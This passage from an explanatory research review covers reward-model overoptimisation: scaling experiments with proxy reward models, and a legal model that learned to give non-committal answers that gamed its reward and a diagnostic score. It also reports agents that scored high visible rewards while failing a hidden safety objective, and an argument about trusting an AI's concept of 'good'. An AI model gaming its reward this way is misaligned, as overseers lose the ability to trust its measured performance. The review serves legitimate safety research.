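where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The reasoning behind the second limit is that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data say nothing about any other answer, so the system can't do better than to pick the best of those. The best of n random draws grows only about as fast as √(2 log n), which is also why the perfect-measure column in the table of plans rises so slowly.

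Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, which learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and measured how much selection it took for the gold score to peak. For the smallest proxy, that amount followed √log M with an R² of 0.992 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with 0.571 for M itself. Log M fit nearly as well, at 0.990, so the evidence is stronger for slow progress than for the exact formula.

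Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%. Doubling it from there would take about 8 × 10²¹ comparisons. The theory also implies that developers should increase K only in proportion to log M, so doubling K would require roughly squaring the number of comparisons. All this assumes that the gold model behaves like people and that answers have independent values. Real reward models may generalise better than the theory predicts, because human preferences have structure that a network can learn. But if the result carries over to them, more data of the same kind will do little to make a learned concept safe under much stronger optimisation.

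Two other studies from 2026 show the problem outside such controlled settings. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose reward depended on surface features of its answers and did not penalise non-committal ones. Non-committal answers score best under any such reward, and the model learned to give them. Its reward rose on 84 held-out examples, but its true performance did not. A diagnostic score meant to catch this kind of failure was just as easy to game.

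The other study, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), adapts a set of simple grid puzzles from 2017 for language models that were not trained on the task. An agent receives a visible reward, while the researchers also track a safety objective that it can't see. Leading models earned high visible rewards but did poorly on the hidden objective, and some behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the puzzle. The result is weak evidence about concepts, because a model might fail such a test either because it lacks the relevant concept or because nobody told it what mattered. But it does show that a capable model can optimise for a flawed measure without any further training.

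### When much depends on "good"

Kulveit applies this worry to the concept of good, on which alignment may depend most. In *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, he writes that models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 have led some people to believe that training can find a general, perhaps even natural, concept of good. If they are right, handing important decisions to AI systems is more likely to go well. Refusing to do so, or retraining such systems to serve narrower human goals, might even be dangerous.

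The alternative is that the model's concept agrees with ours in very many ways, but only within a limited range of conditions. Opus 3 could then be genuinely good in every situation people have seen, yet its alignment would still be brittle once much depended on its judgement. Strong optimisation, with or without an attacker, could find and exploit the remaining differences between the two concepts. Kulveit is therefore wary of adding more reinforcement learning after a model's initial training, and of handing control to AI systems. He says he doesn't know which of the two situations we are in.

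Readers disagreed about how natural "good" is. One argued that human moral instincts are adaptations to life as an intelligent primate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. That would explain why different human cultures arrive at similar ideas of good, and why intelligent insects with a different social life might not. Another replied that explaining the instincts that motivate us doesn't settle how we sort the world into concepts. Language models didn't evolve this way, but they may pick up the concept from text written by people who did.

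Kulveit's example, the multi-resolution image classifier, has become less reassuring since Zhang and colleagues designed better attacks on it. They could tell that these attacks had succeeded because anyone can see that an altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. But if a powerful system searched for the best plan and returned something strange, people might disagree about whether it had found a flaw in its concept of good or something good that they hadn't thought of.
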